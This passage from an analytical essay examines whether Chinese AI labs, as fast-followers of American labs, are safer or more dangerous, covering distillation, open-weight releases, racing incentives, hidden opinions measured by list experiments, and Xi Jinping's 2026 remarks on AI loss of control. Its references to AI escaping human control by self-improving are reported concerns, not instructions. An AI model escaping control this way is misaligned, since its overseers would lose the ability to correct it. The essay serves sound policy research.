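2. The leader reaches each level of ability first, so people find out what goes wrong before the latecomer arrives.
3. The latecomer learns from this and corrects its own model.

Nathan Labenz suspected that Chinese start-ups reason roughly like this. The second premise has mostly held so far, since Epoch AI's index shows that American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025, when its data end. Chinese engineers can also read the long reports that American labs publish on how their models misbehave.

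The first premise is much weaker, because an American model's good record is poor evidence that a Chinese model of the same ability is safe. An American model that has been on sale for a year without a disaster usually has safeguards, and its developer can watch for misuse and block users. The Chinese model may have weaker safeguards, and anyone who has downloaded its weights can remove them.

Seven months is also too short to test for rare events. If models of a certain ability had a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster, there would be about a 97% chance of no disaster in the first seven months. A follower could easily mistake the absence of a disaster for evidence of safety.

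The argument works better for problems that appear quickly and that everyone can see. The developer who drew on METR's work to control agents is an example, because the team noticed a danger and used what Americans had already learned about it. But being a latecomer doesn't force a lab to do this.

### Whether a latecomer is more dangerous

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. A latecomer copies the leader's abilities more easily than its safeguards.
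2. A lab that is behind cuts testing to catch up.
3. The latecomer publishes its weights, so nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Latecomers can train their models on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. A lab that wants a model to be good at mathematics can collect a stronger model's solutions to mathematical problems, but it has no commercial need to collect that model's refusals to help with weapons. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation may reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from exchanges with Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning to another model.

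The Korea Times reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of extracting abilities in this way. ABP Live reports that Beijing rejects such accusations as baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the outlet that Kimi K3's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources. The first premise is weaker for labs that rely less on copying.

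There is some experimental support for the second view. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more often. The participants bore the risk themselves, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the lab, so labs could be even more tempted to take risks. But labs can also be held back by colleagues who object and regulators who can refuse a permit, which the participants did not have.

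Most Chinese frontier labs publish their models' weights. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open model with a similar ability may be free to download within months. Defenders would have only that long to prepare.

However, these practices are not exclusive to latecomers. ByteDance is also behind the Americans, but Lambert describes it as the only closed frontier lab in China. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases too. A leading lab that openly released an untested model would be more dangerous than a trailing lab that tested its model and kept it closed.

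Although that objection is right about what causes the danger, being behind probably does make publication more attractive. A lab with the world's ninth-best model gives away less by publishing its weights than the lab with the best one would, and it gets users and free technical feedback in return. Lambert reports in Interconnects that Chinese companies publish partly for this feedback and can keep versions tuned to their own products private.

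### Whether a latecomer is less responsible

The third argument is about how people at a following lab see their own role:

1. A lab is responsible for a danger only to the extent that its choices affect whether or when the danger arrives.
2. American labs will reach each new ability first, whatever Chinese labs do.
3. A Chinese lab's choices therefore make little difference, and its staff feel little responsibility.

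The Moonshot technicians came close to this attitude in their argument about compute, as did the engineers who considered existential danger distant because American models were ahead. Their remarks suggest that the attitude exists but don't show how common it is.

The argument leaves out the effect of a follower on the leader. In the racing model with public information, a second team that closes half the gap also halves the leader's safety level, provided the leader was not already so far ahead that it could be completely safe and still win. The second team therefore makes a disaster more likely even if it never wins. A similar effect follows outside the model if, as Dario Amodei writes, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. A Chinese lab that catches up by three months would then take three months off any American slowdown.

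A follower can also create a new danger by making an existing capability available to more people. If an American lab lets only a few vetted customers use a model that is good at breaking into computers, a Chinese lab that publishes an equivalent model gives criminals access to that capability too. Its staff might reply that another Chinese lab would soon have published one anyway, but if five labs all reason this way, such a model will be published because each of them expects it to be.

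These objections show that it would be a mistake to feel that the decisions are made elsewhere, but people can still sincerely feel this way. This is especially true of interns when someone else at their own company really does make the decisions.

### The fast-follower thesis

Lambert calls Chinese companies "perfect fast-followers" largely because of how their researchers work. They do the unglamorous tasks he admired and are less likely than Americans to fight for their own ideas. He contrasts this with Meta's Llama team, which is rumoured to have collapsed because of such conflicts. Students also come to the field without attachments to older methods, and China has many people who are good at solving problems already shown to be solvable.

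That last point explains why published American methods are so useful. A follower doesn't need the leader's code if it knows an approach works. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's estimate that many Chinese companies roughly caught up with the best open models in only six months, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success.

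Chinese labs also follow each other. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays claims, which the newsletter had not verified, from a person at a frontier lab that Kimi 2.5 and GLM 5 build on DeepSeek's published models. If the claims are true, DeepSeek is a first mover within China, though a latecomer globally. Labs that wait for its models would get the results of months of expensive work for free, which is the free-riding that Montgomery and Lieberman describe.

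Copying has limits. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Copying may also become harder as American labs disclose less. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that labs increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before an answer.

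Lambert's explanation is largely cultural, but a shortage of money and chips would lead to much the same behaviour, as Lin Junyang's account of Qwen suggested. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lieberman warns that studies of pioneers can confuse causes in a similar way, since pioneers may succeed because they were skilled rather than because they were first.

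Resources can't be the whole explanation, either. ByteDance and Alibaba are much richer than DeepSeek, yet Lambert found that Chinese labs admired DeepSeek's research most. Liang's insistence on originality may have helped. Some technical leaders told Lambert that a more adventurous research culture was unlikely soon because it would require changes to education and incentives.

Lieberman's theory also suggests that not all of them should follow. He thinks the strategy suits established companies, which can wait for a design to succeed and then use their sales networks and production capacity to reach a mass market. That describes Alibaba and ByteDance well. Start-ups such as Moonshot lack those networks, so in his view they would normally do better as pioneers. Free weights may be partly a way around this, because they let a start-up reach developers worldwide without a sales network.

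Some Chinese companies may not mind being second. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, told the Center for Humane Technology that outside a few frontier labs such as DeepSeek, most Chinese companies were focused on applications. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, argues in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that the important contest is over how widely each country uses AI, not who reaches AGI first. A company that aims for wide use, such as in every factory in Guangdong, can succeed with a model that is seven months old.

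### If a Chinese lab took the lead

A Chinese lead on a single ranking would change little. Kimi K3 matched or beat Claude in some tests in July and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, but The Korea Times reports that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September. In a later Tom's Hardware comparison on that index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. Part of the decline came from a change in how the index works. A Chinese lead would matter to safety only if it were in abilities that can do great harm, such as finding security flaws or automating AI research.

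A Chinese lab that took the lead would meet new dangers before anyone else. There would be no American model of similar ability that had already been on the market for months, and no American report on how such a model tends to misbehave. The lab's staff might start to worry more, or they might lack the habits and tools to look for a danger that nobody had described to them.

If a Chinese lab took the lead and published its weights, American labs could study the model and use their greater compute to overtake it. Defenders would also not have had months with a stronger closed model, as they do when a latecomer publishes. The lab would therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to keep its best model closed. If DeepSeek were in that position and still published its best model, that would be strong evidence that Liang's commitment to openness is more than a latecomer's strategy.

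The most dangerous time could be when a Chinese lab overtakes an American one. In the racing model, a leader of any nationality takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller, so precautions are weakest when two labs are almost level. A Chinese lab that was two weeks ahead would have to keep any extra testing under two weeks to stay ahead, and the American lab would have the same reason to skip tests that Chinese labs have now, when they are behind.

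## How far public and private statements reveal belief

Nearly all the evidence on what Chinese researchers believe is what they have told other people, such as investors, foreign visitors or conference audiences. The researchers may have had reasons to say things they didn't believe, or to say nothing.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or political pressure. He used it to explain why Soviet power collapsed so quickly. When many people hide the same opinion, each underestimates how many others share it, and a small event can bring it into the open.

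Suppose ten engineers at a lab privately fear that AI will escape human control. The first will say so only after one other person has, the second only after two have, and so on up to ten. Nobody is willing to go first, so they all stay silent. If a respected scientist then voices the fear, the first engineer joins in. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the second engineer, and soon all ten have spoken. A visitor would think the engineers had suddenly changed their minds, although they had held the same fear all along.

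Pressure in China could lead researchers to either understate or overstate their concern about AI risk. The state promotes AI and the labs sell it, so an engineer with serious doubts may talk only about its benefits. But once national leaders have voiced concern, a researcher who dismisses the idea of runaway AI may still mention "loss of control" in a funding application.

People may also keep quiet for fear of being judged, not only for political reasons. A tour guide in Beijing told Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution that people can't say certain things to anyone in Chinese society, but can say them to ByteDance's chatbot Doubao because it won't judge them. She said she would have kept such things to herself before Doubao existed. Silence can therefore hide an opinion, but it can also come from indifference, company secrecy or the feeling that society's future is not an engineer's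 business. Lambert and Wang explained that feeling in different ways.

### Measuring what people hide

A list experiment lets people express a sensitive opinion without telling anyone that they hold it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Each person in the control group reads a few harmless statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. Each person in the treatment group does the same with the same list plus a sensitive statement.

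Suppose the control group agrees with 2.10 of four statements on average, and the treatment group with 2.75 of five. Because only chance decided who went into which group, the difference must come from the extra statement:

2.75 − 2.10 = 0.65.

About 65% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 90% affirm it when asked directly, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several studies that used this method there. The most recent is by Carter, Carter and Schick, who ran online surveys in June and November 2020 with about 2,000 people each. They set quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Respondents were first asked directly about statements on Communist Party rule, then shown the same statements in lists.

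| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

On average, people overstated their support by 25.5 or 28.5 points (the article gives both figures). An earlier analysis of 21 studies found an average overstatement of 14 points in authoritarian countries. The lists also suggested that nearly 40% of people would not protest because they feared repression, but only about 5% of respondents said this when asked directly.

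Careless answers can produce part of such a gap even if nobody hides their views. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. That difference of 0.5 would be counted as 50% support, so careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%. But if true support for Xi were 94%, about 60% of respondents would have had to answer at random to lower the estimate to 67 or 68%. That is hard to believe, especially as Carter and her colleagues excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents and got similar results when they dropped inattentive ones.

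The lists may also fail to protect people who worry that the state is watching them online, so Carter and her colleagues treat their estimates of support as upper limits. As a sign of this, they note that support was higher for the statement that names Xi than for the vaguer one about the system, though people may simply like Xi better.

Other researchers have found much less concealment. *Making the List* (2022), by Nicholson and Huang, reports that Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 and found a gap of only 4 points. In their own experiments, Nicholson and Huang found that people overstated their trust in the central government but that a majority did trust it. The studies mostly agree that direct questions exaggerate support for the government and that a majority supports it anyway, but they disagree about the size of the exaggeration.

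It is also unclear how much of the exaggeration comes from fear. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which telling Chinese respondents that a survey was affiliated with the Party did not make their answers more politically correct. Frightened respondents should have reacted to the affiliation, unless they already assumed that the Party could read any survey.

In *In Government We Trust*, Huang, Intawan and Nicholson tried to avoid relying on deliberate answers by testing how quickly people associate the government with good or bad words. They found that the Chinese public intuitively trusted the government, but that this trust was unrelated to the trust people reported. Carter and her colleagues object that people who have learned to be careful may also produce the safe association quickly.

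### Why the gap doesn't transfer to AI risk

The 25 points should not be subtracted from any figure for Chinese researchers' optimism about AI or added to any figure for their concern. A question about the Communist Party has one well-known safe answer, but official AI policy calls for both rapid development and human control, so a respondent who wants to please the authorities could sound hopeful or worried. Only 17% of the students at Tsinghua and Peking University said they worried that AI could threaten the human race, and the list experiments don't show whether the true share is higher or lower.

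The list experiments also sampled the general public. In these experiments, Carter and her colleagues found that college graduates supported the Party more than people with little schooling did, by 10 to 20 points on some questions. Lab staff are among the most educated people in China, so the national average may not describe them even on questions about the Party. An engineer who talks about AI risk may also be less afraid of the police than of a manager who thinks such talk will put off customers.

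Some researchers may also have no settled opinion to hide. People usually know whether they support their government, but an engineer can work on language models for years without deciding how likely the models are to cause human extinction. Labenz met people in China who complained about censorship and then defended it as good for everyone else. Such people may sincerely give different answers on different days.

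### Xi's remarks on loss of control

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and gave the opening speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI must always remain under human control. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also encouraged open source and objected to countries stretching national security to cover AI.

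Xi's Chinese sentence is less specific than readers of AI safety research might assume, because his term 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", leaves open who loses control of what. The speech is also hard to translate. The official translators rendered *anquan* as "security" in one place and "safety and security" in another. Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but the translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security", which leaves out the balance with development.

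*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for allies in Beijing. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), Lea Thome of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, instead treats the speech as part of China's attempt to lead global AI governance and doesn't mention loss of control.

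Several specialists took positions in between in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments on the conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said Xi had made his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. But she pointed out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI. The best hint she found that they do was Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in the models.

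Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change in emphasis and linked it to the progress of Chinese models. She wrote that when those models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". The analysts may disagree partly because the speech had several audiences. A sentence about loss of control can reassure foreign governments and guide Chinese regulators' work, whether or not Xi personally fears AI.

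The speech is more useful as evidence of what others can now say. Karson Elmgren argues in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that Chinese experts have considerable freedom to comment until the top leadership settles on a policy. Once it has, they generally avoid contradicting it, and some repeat it because they are told to. A scientist who warned of loss of control before July 2026 is therefore more likely to have believed the warning than one who first gave it afterwards.

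An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 30% of scientists are worried throughout, but the speech makes both worried and unworried scientists more willing to issue a warning:

| | Before the speech | After the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Worried scientists who warn in public | 20% | 50% |
| Unworried scientists who warn in public | 2% | 25% |
| All scientists who warn in public | 7.4% | 32.5% |
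| Chance that a scientist who warns is worried | 81% | 46% |
| Chance that a silent scientist is worried | 26% | 22% |

Public warnings more than quadruple although nobody has become more worried, and each warning is weaker evidence of belief. Silence is little evidence of belief before or after the speech. If a scientist publicly dismissed loss of control after the speech, that would be stronger evidence, because he would be going against the president.

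The real change was more gradual than in the example. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" in 2023, as MIRI records, and Zeng Yi spoke about extinction at the same Security Council briefing. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Xi had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" nine days before the conference, according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). So the earlier warnings are good evidence of concern, but they weren't acts of dissent.

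Labs' actions after the speech may reveal more than their staff's statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. A staged release can lose a company users, so it is harder to fake than a statement, though Z.ai may have had commercial reasons for it. The ByteDance department could work on almost anything that counts as *anquan* (safety or security). Both also came after Xi had spoken, and in the same months that a Chinese AI regulator warned about loss of control, so the companies may have been responding to officials.

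### Hosts and visitors

The labs that hosted the SAIL group in spring 2026 had something to gain from the visit. Lingua Sinica reports that the anonymous source in *The Beijing News* also hoped the exposure would lead companies such as Apple and Walmart to adopt Chinese models. A host with that aim would want to seem competent and harmless, and might describe his own models as safe whatever he thought of AI in general.

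The answers also depended on who was speaking and how formal the setting was. A Moonshot researcher gave the group a practical and slightly unflattering reason for open source, saying that without it "no-one knows who we are". At another company, a non-technical employee told them that open source was in the company's DNA. Lingua Sinica could not get clear answers about the internet regulator in conference rooms, but heard in a late-night conversation that the regulator was leaving the labs largely alone for now.

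Visitors can influence the answers too. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe going to China in the spring, where they "made the American case" about loss of control. A Chinese expert who then agreed with them might have held that view for years, or might have been polite. Nathan Lambert's hosts knew him as an expert on open models and were eager to exchange technical knowledge with him, so it is unsurprising that he heard more about training than about extinction.

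Labenz admits that the people he met were mostly English speakers, whom he calls a social class of their own. They are more likely to have studied abroad and to read American arguments about AI, which could make them more worried than their colleagues. They may also know better what an American wants to hear. He kept to Chatham House rules, under which a listener may repeat what someone said but not reveal who said it. The rules make it safer to speak frankly, but they also mean readers can't check whether two striking remarks came from the same person.

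Some people risk more than an awkward conversation if they speak frankly. An engineer who hopes to attend conferences abroad could reasonably decide not to attract attention, although the travel ban on some Manus executives is weak evidence of the risk to ordinary engineers because it arose from a blocked takeover. Visitors face milder pressure. Because Labenz had entered on a business visa, he followed advice to publish nothing until he was home. A writer who wants to be invited back also has a reason to write favorably.

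### The same pressures in American labs

Staff at American labs face most of the same pressures as Chinese researchers, except that no ruling party can close their company for a political mistake. They have managers, confidential work and often shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, and communications staff sit in on their interviews.

At American labs, however, social pressure may encourage researchers to express concern about existential risk. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic both signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, so a junior researcher at either company who signed was agreeing with a superior. Most signatories were probably sincere, but a researcher who finds the subject tedious may not say so at a lab where colleagues discuss the probability of doom over lunch. Researchers at American labs could therefore appear more worried than they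 are, while those at Chinese labs appear less worried than they are.

The contrast also reflects who each group talked to. Palisade Research's interviews with Western lab employees overrepresented safety teams, while the SAIL group mostly met model builders. Comparing these conversations would make the Americans look more afraid even if opinion in the two countries were identical.

### A better study

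A better study would start with a list of everyone, including interns, who does research or engineering at the six Chinese frontier labs on a given date. The labs could supply it, but staff would then suspect that their employer could see their answers. The study team could instead build the list from the names on the labs' technical reports and draw a random sample from each lab. That list would miss recent recruits and anyone else the reports leave out, and it would include some people who have since left.

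A survey of this kind may be possible in China. Academics have polled people there on political attitudes since the 1980s and still do, despite a tighter research climate under Xi, according to the China Leadership Monitor. A Chinese university would be a better sponsor than a foreign institute, though staff might be wary of both. The team could also name a different sponsor to each random half of the sample and compare the answers.

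Respondents would answer in Chinese through an anonymous link. Corvino and Li paid the students through WeChat, but the researchers running this survey should not, and could offer a donation to charity instead. They should ask separately about extinction, an AI-assisted pandemic and systems that people can't shut down. Any question about *anquan* should specify which kind. "I don't know" and "I prefer not to answer" should be separate options. If many more people declined to answer the question about extinction than one about programming tools, that would be a sign of caution.

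A randomly chosen half of the sample could read Xi's sentence about loss of control before answering. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes this technique, called priming, as a way to measure the influence of context. If that half reported much more concern than the other, that would suggest that some answers depend on what the leadership has approved, although being reminded of the danger could also make people worry more.

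The list experiment would include a sensitive statement such as "There is a real chance that AI will cause human extinction". The harmless statements should be opinions that nobody can check, such as "Benchmarks have too much influence on research". They should also be chosen so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them, because someone who agrees with every item on the list reveals their view of the sensitive one.

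The main difficulty is the number of people it needs. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for a list experiment is

1.96 × √(2/*n*),

where *n* is the number of people in each group. With 200 in each, the margin is about 20 percentage points, while a direct question to all 400 would have a margin of about 5. To get the list's margin down to 10 points, the researchers would need about 770 people in each group. They could roughly halve that by giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them. Even so, they would have to persuade almost 800 busy engineers to take part, and could detect only large amounts of concealment.

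The team should repeat the survey every six months with the same wording. A single wave can show a gap between direct answers and the list, but several waves can help to separate a change in belief from a change in what people feel able to say:

| Invented result | Direct question | List estimate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern becomes easier to admit | 20% → 40% | 40% → 40% | Opinion is the same, but fewer people hide it |
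| Concern spreads | 20% → 40% | 40% → 60% | More people believe in the risk, and some still hide it |
| Concern becomes expected | 20% → 60% | 40% → 40% | Some people now claim a concern they don't have |

Each wave of the survey should use a new sample. Following the same people would measure change more precisely, but it would require a record linking each person's answers over time, which many engineers would rightly distrust.
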